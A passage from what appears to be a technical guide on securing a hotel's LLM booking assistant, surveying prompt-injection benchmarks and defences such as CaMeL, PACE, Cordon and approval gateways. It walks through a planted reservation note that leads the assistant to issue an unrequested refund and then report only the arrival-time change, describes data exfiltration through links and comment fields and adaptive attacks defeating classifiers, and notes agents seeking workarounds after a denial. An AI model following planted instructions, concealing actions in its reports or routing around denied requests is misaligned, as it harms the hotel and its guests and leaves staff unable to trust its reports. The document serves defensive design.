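Even if the example hotel has set up its containers, network rules and credentials correctly, the assistant can still send Mews a valid request that nobody wanted. Jing and colleagues list several ways this can happen, including an agent choosing the wrong tool, passing unsafe arguments or trusting a malicious reply.

The assistant can make honest mistakes without outside influence. For example, it might confuse two guests with the same surname, read 3/4 as 4 March when the guest meant 3 April, or waive a fee because it misread the hotel's policy.

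Prompt injection is a particular risk for booking agents because they read a lot of text written by outsiders, including reservation notes, reviews and other hotels' descriptions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes a case study of a booking assistant. In its examples, a hotel's description makes the agent always choose that hotel, or book an expensive suite for someone who wanted a simple room. Ordinary test runs are a poor guide to this risk because an attacker can keep trying until they find an attack that works, then reuse it.

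An agent can leak data even when it does what the user asked. For example, it may make the correct booking but include personal data that the recipient shouldn't have. An attacker can cause this with planted text, or the agent can send one guest's confirmation to another by mistake.

### From a reservation note to a wrong refund

The hotel's current setup doesn't let the assistant issue refunds. Suppose the hotel allows them so that the assistant can return fees charged by mistake. A guest booking through a travel site writes in the notes field that the hotel owes him 95 euros from an earlier stay and that whoever opens the booking should pay it back. He may believe he is owed the money. Later, a receptionist asks the assistant to change his arrival time to 9 p.m.

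| Step | Which control sees it | What that control can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The guest writes the note on the travel site | None of the hotel's controls | |
| The channel manager sends the booking to the PMS | The PMS, which stores the note as text | Whether the note is a preference or an instruction |
| The assistant looks up the reservation | The network rules and the Mews tool service, which allow look-ups | How the model will react to the note |
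| The model follows the note as an instruction | None, because this happens inside the model | |
| The model writes a refund call for 95 euros | The Mews tool service, which allows refunds and logs the call | That the receptionist asked only for a new arrival time |
| The PMS refunds the money | The PMS, which receives valid tokens and a real payment to refund | That nobody at the hotel approved it |
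| The assistant says that it has changed the arrival time | The message log | That the reply leaves out the refund |

The PMS can't distinguish an injection from a mistake, because it would receive the same refund call if the assistant had misread the refund policy. As with the mistaken March cancellation, software or a person has to compare the call with the original request to notice the problem. In a simulator, comparing the whole database would reveal the extra refund, but only if the developer had included such a note in the test data.

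### Guest data in permitted fields

When the assistant books an overflow room, the other hotel needs the guest's name and dates. If the booking form has a comments field, the assistant could put a passport number or another guest's details there. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hotel's description makes the agent add the user's data to the comments. Network rules don't prevent this because the data goes to an approved booking system.

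Replies to guests can also leak data. An attacker may get the agent to write a link that contains private information. When the guest clicks the link, that information is sent to the attacker's server. An image address can leak data the same way without a click if the chat program loads images automatically. To prevent both, the hotel's messaging software can remove any link or image address that isn't on the hotel's list of approved addresses.

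Some users will ask the agent directly for other people's data. In the booking case study, one user reserves a table and also asks what allergies earlier customers reported, and another asks whether a friend has any bookings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving the agent no more access than the person it is acting for. The example hotel could tie each conversation to one guest's profile and have the Mews tool service refuse look-ups of anyone else. It would first have to verify who is writing, since a stranger may know a guest's surname and arrival date.

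The hotel can also withhold data the model doesn't need. A look-up for changing an arrival time can omit identity documents and free-text notes, and without the note, nothing would have prompted the model to issue the refund. But staff may have written in the same field that the guest uses a wheelchair, so tasks that involve choosing a room still need the notes.

Searching outgoing calls for private data is less reliable. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. It searches the arguments for known secrets, including several encoded forms, but can miss data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. A filter might therefore catch a passport number but miss a sentence about a guest's medical treatment.

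### AgentDojo and its travel tasks

Much of the research on prompt injection uses the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. The travel agency has 28 tools, which agents use to find and reserve hotels, restaurants, flights and rental cars. Waghmare and Sufi's replay also used runs from *AgentDojo*.

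Each travel test combines one of 20 user tasks with one of seven attacker goals, which makes 140 of the benchmark's 629 tests. For example, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, but an attacker has planted text in the data to make the agent reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris.

The benchmark measures two main rates. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the agent does everything the attacker wanted. Ordinary code calculates both rates, mainly from the simulated data after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because the planted text might have fooled it too.

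| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

These figures cover all four settings. The first column roughly indicates how often models made mistakes when there was no attacker. Even the best model failed about 22% of these tasks, though some failures may have been harmless, such as stopping too early.

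Command R+ was hard to attack partly because it used tools poorly. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the planted instruction. A hotel that switches to a more capable model should therefore repeat its injection tests.

One of the travel goals was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, so the attack success rate was 0%, but it often did one. A hotel would consider either action a serious failure, so it should count partial successes in its own tests.

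The attack's success also depended heavily on its wording. Against GPT-4o, the most effective wording worked about ten times as often as each of three others. A low attack success rate with one fixed wording is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### Injection results from 2026

Newer models may do well on the old tests partly because they recognise the attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably trained on widely used attack wordings, including AgentDojo's.

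Some 2026 models are still very vulnerable. Li, Wang and colleagues ran AgentDojo on three models without any added defence. The most successful group of attacks for each model worked in 48% of tests on Qwen-3.8-27B, 99.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 100% on GPT-5.6 Luna. These figures are worst cases, so they overstate the typical risk. On a smaller set of tests, the overall success rate for Qwen was 37.4%. The main results don't show travel separately, and none of the three models is from Anthropic or Google.

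The rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. On AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, the worst group of attacks succeeded in 19.5% to 32.5% of tests on the same three models. A hotel can't use these rates, or the earlier task scores, as estimates for its own assistant.

Defences that work against fixed attacks can fail when the attacker adapts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on tasks that included AgentDojo's travel suite. PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injections in incoming text, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The attacker needed to know only whether each attempt had worked. A dishonest hotel guest could find that out by checking whether a refund had arrived.

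### Separating the plan from untrusted text

All four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context. In the refund example, the receptionist's request and the guest's note would both go to the model that chooses the tool calls. Several defences keep the two kinds of text apart, so the system can stay safe even if the model can't recognise an attack.

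The simplest is to make a fixed plan before reading any outside text. For the receptionist's request, the model could write a short program:

```python
booking = find_reservation("R-207")
set_arrival_time(booking["id"], "21:00")
```

Ordinary software then runs these two lines. The note comes back with the reservation, but the note can't add a refund because the program has no refund step.

Some tasks require the agent to read the note, such as when the receptionist asks what arrival time the guest gave. In the dual-LLM pattern, the planning model passes the note to a second model that has no tools and can only extract the time. Software stores the answer under a name such as `arrival`, and the planning model uses that name without seeing the answer.

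The second model can still be misled into returning the wrong time. Software can reject anything that isn't a valid time, but this doesn't work for free text such as the body of an email. If the second model rates hotels from their descriptions, a hotel can improve its rating with a dishonest description.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses this separation and also tracks where data came from. The planning model turns the user's request into a program, and the software that runs the program restricts how outside data can affect each call. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Fides, another system from 2025, gives data two kinds of label. Integrity labels record whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value, and confidentiality labels limit where the value can go.

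The example hotel could use labels to enforce rules such as these:

- A refund amount must come from the hotel's payment records or a member of staff, so the 95 euros in the note wouldn't qualify.
- A confirmation must go to the address in the guest's profile.
- Data from identity documents can go to Mews but not into a message or a booking's comments field.

These rules don't prevent the mistake from earlier sections, in which the assistant cancels the March reservation instead of the Friday one. Both reservation identifiers come from Mews, which is trusted, so tracking where data came from can't show which reservation the guest meant.

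The system in *PACE* also checks whether the user's request authorises the effects of each call. The receptionist's request would authorise a new arrival time for one reservation, but not a refund. Only the trusted request can grant authority, so nothing in the note can extend it. The check could also catch some of the agent's own mistakes, but only where the request is specific enough to rule out the wrong call.

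### The cost in completed tasks

A fixed plan works badly when the agent has to change course. Li, Wen and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of course, so they designed 60 that do. Each of the 60 also includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows their results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
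|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with special symbols | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Screens outside text for injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the tools before the agent reads any data | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | Updates the agent's tool permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departure from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
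| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack, but the model using it completed no tasks. The other three models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL. The 2026 models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested with it completed at most 3.75% of AgentDyn's tasks.

The drawback is smaller for a hotel than in these tasks, because many hotel requests, such as changing an arrival time, need no replanning. The researchers also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, whereas a hotel assistant could ask the receptionist. The drawback is probably larger than in AgentDojo, where very few tasks require a change of plan.

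On AgentDojo, Li, Wang and colleagues found that the three 2026 models completed 35% to 60% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 76% without a defence. The worst group of attacks still succeeded in up to 36% of tests, whereas Li, Wen and colleagues attribute a near-zero rate to CaMeL on the same benchmark. The difference may come from the models, the attacks or how the researchers set CaMeL up. They were also comparing CaMeL with their own system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

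Turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026). Garby's system, a small programming language that labels every value, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without the checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Banking tasks are usually more predictable than handling an overbooked night, so a hotel shouldn't expect the same result.

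The *PACE* system did better in its developers' tests. On AgentDojo, models using it completed between 60% and 75% of tasks, within three percentage points of their scores without a defence. The most effective group of attacks succeeded in 0% to 8% of tests, depending on the model.

A test of the system's parts with Qwen suggests why. Without a defence, Qwen completed 76.8% of a selected set of AgentDojo tasks. This fell to 13.6% with only the part that tracks where data came from, and to 64.6% with only the check on what the user had authorised. Either part alone stopped every attack in that set, so the authorisation check gave the same protection with a much smaller drop in completed tasks.

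However, the researchers wrote policies for each benchmark before the final runs, and a hotel would have to write its own. The configuration they tested can also let a blocked call through after a second check, so the strongest mathematical guarantees don't cover every decision. On a selected set of AgentDyn tasks, the full system cut Qwen's completion rate from 66.7% to 33.3%.

None of the 30 attacks that adapted to the system succeeded, compared with 21 of 30 against the undefended agent. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 11%. If it were only 5% and attempts were independent, a guest who planted 20 notes would have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

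### When the guest's text is the request

These defences are designed for cases where a trusted user gives the instructions and outside text only supplies data. At a hotel, the guest is often both the outsider and the person making the request. If the assistant ignored every instruction in a guest's message, it couldn't cancel a booking when the guest asked.

Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user had specified. In the first group, the user gave both the action and its details. In the second, the user gave only the action, and the agent found the details in outside text. In the third, the user named no action, and the agent did whatever the outside text requested. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group.

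| Hotel task | Who chooses the action | How well a fixed plan works |
|---|---|---|
| A receptionist gives a reservation number and a new arrival time | The receptionist | Well |
| A receptionist asks the assistant to copy the arrival time from a note | The receptionist, while the guest supplies the time | Well, if software checks the time |
| The assistant finds an overflow room and the first hotel refuses | The hotel's staff at first, then the assistant after the refusal | Only if the plan covers refusals |
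| A guest asks to cancel her own booking | The guest | Well, once the hotel has confirmed who she is and limited her to her own bookings |
| A wedding planner emails a mixture of changes and questions about 30 rooms | The planner | Poorly, because the email determines the number and kind of calls |
| A manager tells the assistant to deal with all the morning's messages | Whoever wrote each message | Poorly, unless each message has its own restricted session |

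The last task is close to what the hotel bought the assistant for. The hotel can make it safer by treating each message as a request from its sender, who has authority only over their own bookings. Then one guest's message can't cancel another guest's room. But the planner needs authority over all 30 rooms, so a forged email in the planner's name could still do a lot of damage.

These limits don't stop a guest from asking for something the hotel doesn't owe. If the man who wrote the note about 95 euros makes the same claim in a message, he is openly asking for a refund, and the assistant is right to treat it as a request. Separating the models or tracking the text can't establish whether he is owed the money, so the hotel has to check its payment records and find out whether any staff member promised him a refund.

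## Checking a live call before it takes effect

To catch an unjustified refund or a wrong cancellation, the hotel has to check the assistant's call against the hotel's records before the call reaches Mews. The gateway does this check. In the example hotel, the gateway belongs in the Mews tool service, which the agent program can't bypass.

### From the model's call to the PMS

When the model writes a call to cancel the guest's Friday stay, the gateway takes six steps:

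1. It validates the arguments against the tool's schema and writes out every default, so that an email to the guest is always a deliberate choice.
2. It looks up the reservation in Mews, including the guest, dates, current state and cancellation fee. It doesn't rely on what the model read earlier.
3. It applies the hotel's rules and decides whether to allow, hold or refuse the call.
4. It builds a preview of the effects.
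5. If the rules require approval, it shows the preview to the guest or a member of staff and waits.
6. It looks up the reservation again and sends the call if nothing in the preview has changed.

For the Friday stay, the preview could read: "Cancel Friday 12 February, one night. Charge 180 euros. Email the guest." Ordinary software should generate this text from the Mews record, because a model that has mixed up two bookings may also describe the wrong one.

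If the look-up fails, the gateway should hold the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has separate results for a violation and for missing evidence. The version tested blocks the action in both cases.

### Five rules for the example hotel

The hotel could start with these rules:

- A guest can cancel only her own reservation, after the hotel has verified who she is.
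- She must pick the stay from a list of her bookings that ordinary software shows her.
- If cancelling costs anything, she must accept the amount.
- Staff decide on reservations that belong to a group or have a closed bill.
- On an overbooked night, the assistant can cancel a guest's room only after another hotel has confirmed a room for her.

The first four could look like this in code, with simplified field names:

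```python
def check_guest_cancellation(args, session, pms):
    ids = args["ReservationIds"]
    if len(ids) != 1:
        return "refuse", "One reservation per call"
    booking = pms.read_reservation(ids[0])       # a fresh look-up
    if booking.guest != session.verified_guest:
        return "refuse", "Not this guest's reservation"
    if session.chosen_reservation is None:
        return "hold", "Guest must pick a stay"
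    if booking.id != session.chosen_reservation:
        return "refuse", "Guest picked another stay"
    if booking.in_group or booking.bill_closed:
        return "hold", "Staff must decide"
    if booking.fee_now > session.accepted_fee:   # starts at 0
        return "hold", "Guest must accept the fee"
    args["PostCancellationFee"] = booking.fee_now > 0
    return "allow", None
```

The `session` record holds the guest's verified identity and her answers. The messaging software fills it in, and the model can't change it. The table shows the code's results for the guest, who has two reservations, R-101 for Friday and R-102 for March.

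| Call from the model | What the guest has done | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel R-101 | Picked Friday and accepted the fee of 180 euros | Allowed |
| Cancel R-101 | Picked Friday but hasn't seen the fee | Held until she accepts the fee |
| Cancel R-102 | Picked Friday | Refused |

Only the second rule catches the mistaken March cancellation. It requires an extra tap from the guest, even when her message was clear. She can also tap the wrong stay, although she is much more likely than the model to know which one she meant.

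*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another way after someone denies a request. An assistant that can't cancel the March stay might shorten it to one night, so the rules on ownership and choice of stay must also cover changes to reservations.

The gateway also needs a limit on repeated attempts. Claude Code's automatic check hands decisions back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The hotel could similarly pass the conversation to a receptionist after repeated blocks.

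### Why the rules need live state

The first two calls in the table are identical, so no rule based only on the tool's name and arguments could allow one and hold the other. Labels on tools have the same limitation. OpenAI requires developers of ChatGPT apps to label tools that create, update or delete data, but a tool's label is the same for every reservation.

The correct decision can also change while a call is waiting. Suppose somebody else edits a reservation once a day on average, at random times. The chance of an edit during a ten-minute wait for approval is about 1 in 145. If the gateway looks up the reservation again one second before sending the call, the chance of an edit after that check is about 1 in 86,000. The gateway can't eliminate this risk, because the Mews cancel call has no argument that makes it fail if the reservation has changed.

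An approval should therefore apply only to the exact call the person saw. If the fee rises or the model changes an argument, the gateway has to request a new approval.

### What Booking.com and Apaleo let an agent do

A provider can reduce the need for these checks by limiting what its MCP server can do. Booking.com's server can't create orders. The example tools in its guide, *Build a custom integration*, only search for accommodation, rooms, attractions, cars and flights, or answer questions about a property.

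An agent connected only to this server can't make bookings, which prevents wrong bookings but also stops it from booking an overflow room. The hotel needs another API for that and has to build the checks itself. The server's list of tools varies between accounts and can change over time, so the gateway should pass on only the tools that the hotel has approved. Otherwise, a new tool that makes bookings could reach the model as soon as Booking.com enabled it.

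Apaleo lets agents do everything its open API can do, such as moving a charge or extending a stay. Apaleo says the user will see a preview of every change and must approve it before it takes effect. In its demonstration, the user chooses between "Allow once" and "Deny". A hotel can also give each employee the MCP Read or MCP Manage role for each property, so a trainee with MCP Read could ask about arrivals but not change them.

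An agent that must wait for confirmation can't work unattended. A receptionist can answer a prompt during the day, but there may be nobody to answer one if a guest writes to cancel at 3 a.m. Apaleo reduces the number of prompts for bulk work by checking every row of a spreadsheet and then applying all the changes after one approval. Its example creates 23 reservations this way. Checking the rows against the API can find an invalid room type, but probably not a valid date entered for the wrong guest.

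It also isn't clear whether Apaleo's server enforces the confirmation or leaves it to the chat program. In its documentation for an earlier test version, Apaleo told users to set up approvals in Claude or ChatGPT, and described how an agent could connect using a token, without a person signed in. Developers using OpenAI's API can turn off approval for an MCP server, as OpenAI does in an example with read-only tools.

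Chat programs can change their defaults too. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans would, by default, use an automated check instead of asking for approval of each action. If Apaleo's confirmation comes from the chat app, such a change might remove it. A hotel can find out where the confirmation comes from by connecting an Apaleo test account to a client that never asks for approval, then attempting a change.

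### Previews, quotes and holds

Some APIs let the gateway check the terms of a booking before making it. Booking.com's *Orders* describes a preview that validates an order and returns the final price, the payment schedule (including later charges), the cancellation policy and an order token. For an overflow room, the gateway can compare the price with a limit and check whether the hotel could still cancel for free.

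The example request uses version 3.2 of the API. *Demand API (3.2-Beta)* describes this version as a beta that is available to selected partners and may change without notice, so the developer should check which version the hotel's account can use.

A preview doesn't reserve the room, and its price may expire while someone is deciding. If it does, the gateway should request a new quote. Staff can approve a maximum price so they don't have to decide again after every small change. If they approve up to 210 euros for a room quoted at 190, a new quote of 209 euros goes through, but one of 228 needs a new approval.

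A hold reserves the room for a limited time so that it is still available after the approval. Expedia's Rapid API supports such holds. But nobody else can book the room in the meantime. If customers try to book a hotel's last room at random times, once an hour on average, a 30-minute hold has a 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%, chance of turning at least one of them away. An assistant that holds rooms at three hotels while waiting for one answer may cost all three a sale. The gateway should therefore limit how many rooms the assistant can hold, and should release any that the assistant no longer needs.

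Mews has a provisional reservation state called "Optional". The assistant could create optional reservations and leave staff to confirm them. *Confirm reservation*, an independent rendering of Mews's API description, covers the call that changes their state to "Confirmed". This call sends an email by default, so the gateway should explicitly set the field that controls this. The developer should use a demo hotel to find out whether an optional reservation takes the room off sale, and when Mews releases it, because reservations that nobody confirms might block rooms for days.

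None of these features postpones a cancellation. The gateway can only hold the call in a queue, which also keeps the room off sale. If a guest asks to cancel ten minutes before free cancellation ends and a receptionist approves the call half an hour later, the fee will have risen from zero to the price of the first night. The gateway should record when the guest asked, so that staff can waive the fee.

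### Cordon: checking a whole task at once

The gateway described so far checks one call at a time, but the calls on an overbooked night depend on each other, so the hotel needs to check them together.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present software that treats all the calls in a task as one transaction. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Cordon intercepts each call after the model has written the arguments but before anything happens, and attaches it to the current task. It then handles the call according to its effect:

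- When a tool returns data, Cordon records which later calls use that data. This lets it notice, for example, that a message contains a summary of a file with a secret in it.
- It makes changes to local files in a separate copy, called shadow state. The agent sees its own changes there, but the real files stay as they were.
- It puts messages, API calls and other external actions in a queue called the effect outbox, with their destination and content.

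At the end of the task, Cordon checks everything together. If the task passes, Cordon commits it, which means that it copies the local changes to the real files and releases the external actions. If not, it discards both. Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a transaction T as:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T can commit only if it meets three conditions. It must satisfy the current constraints Cₜ, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. All its external effects E must still be in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to reverse its local writes W and deletions D.

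At the example hotel, W and D would be almost empty. The reservations are on Mews's servers, where Cordon can't make a private copy of them, so the cancellation, the overflow booking and the message to the guest would all go into the outbox. The hotel would still benefit from checking them together, but would gain little from Cordon's ability to reverse local changes.

### How Cordon performed in tests

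Chen and colleagues built 45 risky tasks in areas such as coding, office work and customer support, and ran them with an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden action in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45, while defences modelled on existing methods, such as prompt filters and sandbox rules, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards.

In one task, a clean-up command stayed within a folder the agent could use but would have deleted too many files. Cordon counted the deletions in the shadow copy and blocked them. A hotel could use the same kind of check on a call that would cancel hundreds of reservations.

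Cordon's perfect score is limited evidence because the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of failure it checks for and built the competing defences themselves. The tests show that the mechanism works on those failures, but a hotel can't use the score to predict how many unfamiliar mistakes Cordon would catch.

The table gives the cost on the same 45 tasks. The times include waiting for approval.

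| Mode | Mean time per task | Approval requests | Tokens used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, approving every request | 31.4 seconds | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, rejecting risky actions | 23.6 seconds | 36 | 1.42 million |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.1 seconds | 40 | 1.45 million |

Approving every request added about 23% to the mean time. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to risky tasks that ended early, so a hotel shouldn't expect them on ordinary requests. The runs also followed preset approval policies, while a receptionist with a queue at the desk might take several minutes to respond.

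Cordon didn't noticeably reduce the agent's performance on harmless tasks. On a subset of τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the agent passed 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference the researchers attributed to chance.

Cordon can protect only against effects it can detect and delay. It either blocks an unsupported tool or logs that the tool has crossed its boundary. Cordon can't take back an email or a cancellation after releasing it, so the hotel still needs a recovery plan. Cordon is a research prototype, and Chen and colleagues didn't test it on a hotel system.

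Evidence from similar work is even less specific to hotels. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) apply the idea to data-analysis agents and report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents. They recognise that failures involving external tools can result in duplicated actions.

### Calls that can't wait

Keeping every effect in an outbox works only if the agent can continue without the real replies. Look-ups have to run immediately, because the agent can't choose an overflow hotel without knowing which ones have rooms.

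Some writes can't wait either. The assistant needs the other hotel's confirmation before it can tell the guest where to go. If a task includes a card payment, the next step depends on whether the bank accepts it. The assistant may also have to create a reservation before later calls can refer to its identifier. Other writes, such as a message to a guest, an internal note or a cancellation, can usually wait until the end of the task.

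For the overbooked night, the hotel could therefore split the task in two:

1. The assistant searches for a room, and the gateway previews the booking, gets any approval it needs and sends it. The assistant then waits for the real confirmation.
2. The assistant writes the cancellation of the guest's original room and the message to her. The gateway checks both against the confirmation before it sends either.

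If the second part fails, the hotel can still cancel the overflow room, possibly for a fee, which is much better than leaving a guest without a room.

The gateway also has to reply to the model about each queued call, and the reply should make clear that the call is waiting and that nothing has changed yet. If the gateway imitated the success reply from Mews, the assistant might tell the guest that her booking was cancelled while a receptionist could still refuse the cancellation.

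### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's controlled test is stronger evidence. Partway through each session, 1,053 paid testers doing coding work saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of them blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a receptionist who has to face the guest. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

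Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

More informative prompts seem to help. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four prompt designs.

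| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

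Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, so the gateway's rules should stop as many wrong calls as possible before a person sees them.

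### Staff time for 40 writes a day

Suppose the assistant makes 40 writes a day. Twenty-two change an arrival time or an internal note, and ten are cancellations in which the guest chooses the stay to cancel and accepts any fee. The other eight are overflow bookings, group changes and disputed fees.

Staff approve all 40 under the first approval rule but only eight under the second, where the gateway and the guests settle the other 32. The table uses the median of 33.2 seconds for the best design and assumes that each interruption takes another minute of staff time.

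| Rule | Approvals a day | Time spent deciding | Total with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every write | 40 | 22 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Staff approve only the difficult writes | 8 | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

The true totals would be higher if a few decisions took much longer than the median. With the short description, deciding on all 40 would take only 11 minutes, but reviewers in the study approved more than half of the unsafe requests they saw with that description.

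Apaleo advised users of its test version to keep a person involved in refunds, changes to rate plans and cancellations. If hotel staff also approved the ten guest cancellations, they would have 18 approvals a day, which would take about 28 minutes with interruptions.

The second rule saves time, but it is safer only if the gateway sends staff enough of the wrong calls. Suppose one of the 40 writes is wrong, and the gateway sends it to staff with probability q. If staff approve 24.2% of the wrong calls they see, the chance that this one takes effect is (1 − q) + 0.242q, or 1 − 0.758q. If staff were asked about every write with a short description, the chance would be 55%. The second rule is therefore safer if q is above about 59%.

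On these figures, using the best design for all 40 writes would be safest, with a 24.2% chance of letting the wrong call through. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and half of the requests were unsafe. A receptionist who sees one wrong call among 40 would probably be less alert, and Anthropic's testers did much worse when only one prompt in the session was dangerous.

The hotel can also ask staff to approve a whole task instead of each call. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users must reject some plans because they prefer a different one, not because the plan is dangerous, but the difference suggests that people read plans more carefully. For the overbooked night, a receptionist could approve the overflow booking, the cancellation and the message together. The approval would have to specify the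 guest, the dates and the maximum price, so that the assistant couldn't use it for anything else.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, showed users 84% fewer permission prompts when it could run commands inside a sandbox without asking. This approach doesn't help with live cancellations, which take effect outside the sandbox.

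## Handling duplicates, unknown outcomes and reversals

Even when the gateway approves a correct call, the outcome can remain unknown. Suppose the gateway sends a booking for an overflow room and the connection times out before a reply arrives. The hotel can't tell whether the request never reached the booking company, the company booked the room but its reply was lost, or the company is still processing the booking and will complete it in another minute.

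Suppose a hotel's software sends 1,000 booking requests to other hotels and 2% time out, but half of those bookings succeeded. That leaves 20 timeouts and 10 rooms the hotel has booked without knowing it. If the software resends all 20 requests and the retries succeed, the hotel gets the 10 missing rooms but also 10 duplicates, which could cost 1,900 euros at 190 euros each. If the software instead treats every timeout as a success, it sends 10 guests to hotels that have no booking for them.

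At one overflow booking a day, this produces about one duplicate every three months. The 2% is invented, but unclear replies are common in booking systems. Expedia Group's *Common error responses* tells partners to expect up to 5–6% of booking calls to fail with a server error over a day or a week, and warns that the error can occur after Expedia has created the booking.

### How an idempotency key prevents duplicates

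An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiver executes a repeated request only once. The gateway creates the key before the first attempt and saves it. The booking company stores the key with the result and, if the same key arrives again, returns that result instead of booking another room.

The gateway can therefore keep resending until it gets a reply. If the first request was lost, the retry makes the booking. If only the reply was lost, the retry fetches that reply. If the first request is still in progress, only one of the two can take effect.

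In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well agents avoid duplicates with and without keys. Nine recent models worked on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails in six simulated services, while Li's software injected faults and recorded every effect. The billing service followed the rules of the payment company Stripe and returned an error if a key was reused with different details. The table shows how often six leading models duplicated an action when only some of the services accepted keys.

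| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted, but returned a server error | 8% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent saw a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models did well in the first case because they checked whether the action had happened before repeating it. In the third case, the same check found nothing, so they sent the request again and both requests went through. The rate in that case ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In the last case, the agent receives an ordinary success reply and has no reason to check, so only a key in the original request can help. These rates apply to runs with a fault, not to bookings in general.

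When Li let every write accept a key, the overall duplicate rate for four of the models fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a request that was still in progress with its original key 432 times, and none of these repeats produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates from repeating requests in progress came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". *RetryBench* (2026) cites the result and adds that the receiving system must still recognise the repeat.

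The hotel's gateway should therefore create a key itself for each intended booking and attach it to every attempt at that booking. The developer should also turn off automatic retries in the software that sends web requests for calls without a key. In Li's tests, every action happened exactly once in 72% of runs without such retries but in only 50% with them, because the software repeated the action before the model saw an error.

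### Expedia's look-up procedure

Expedia's Rapid API uses the partner's own booking reference for a similar purpose. The procedure in Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests* covers hotels, cars and flights, and for an overflow room it would work like this:

1. The gateway creates a new `affiliate_reference_id`, sends it with the booking and waits up to 90 seconds.
2. If no clear reply arrives, the gateway looks the booking up by that reference and the email address in the booking.
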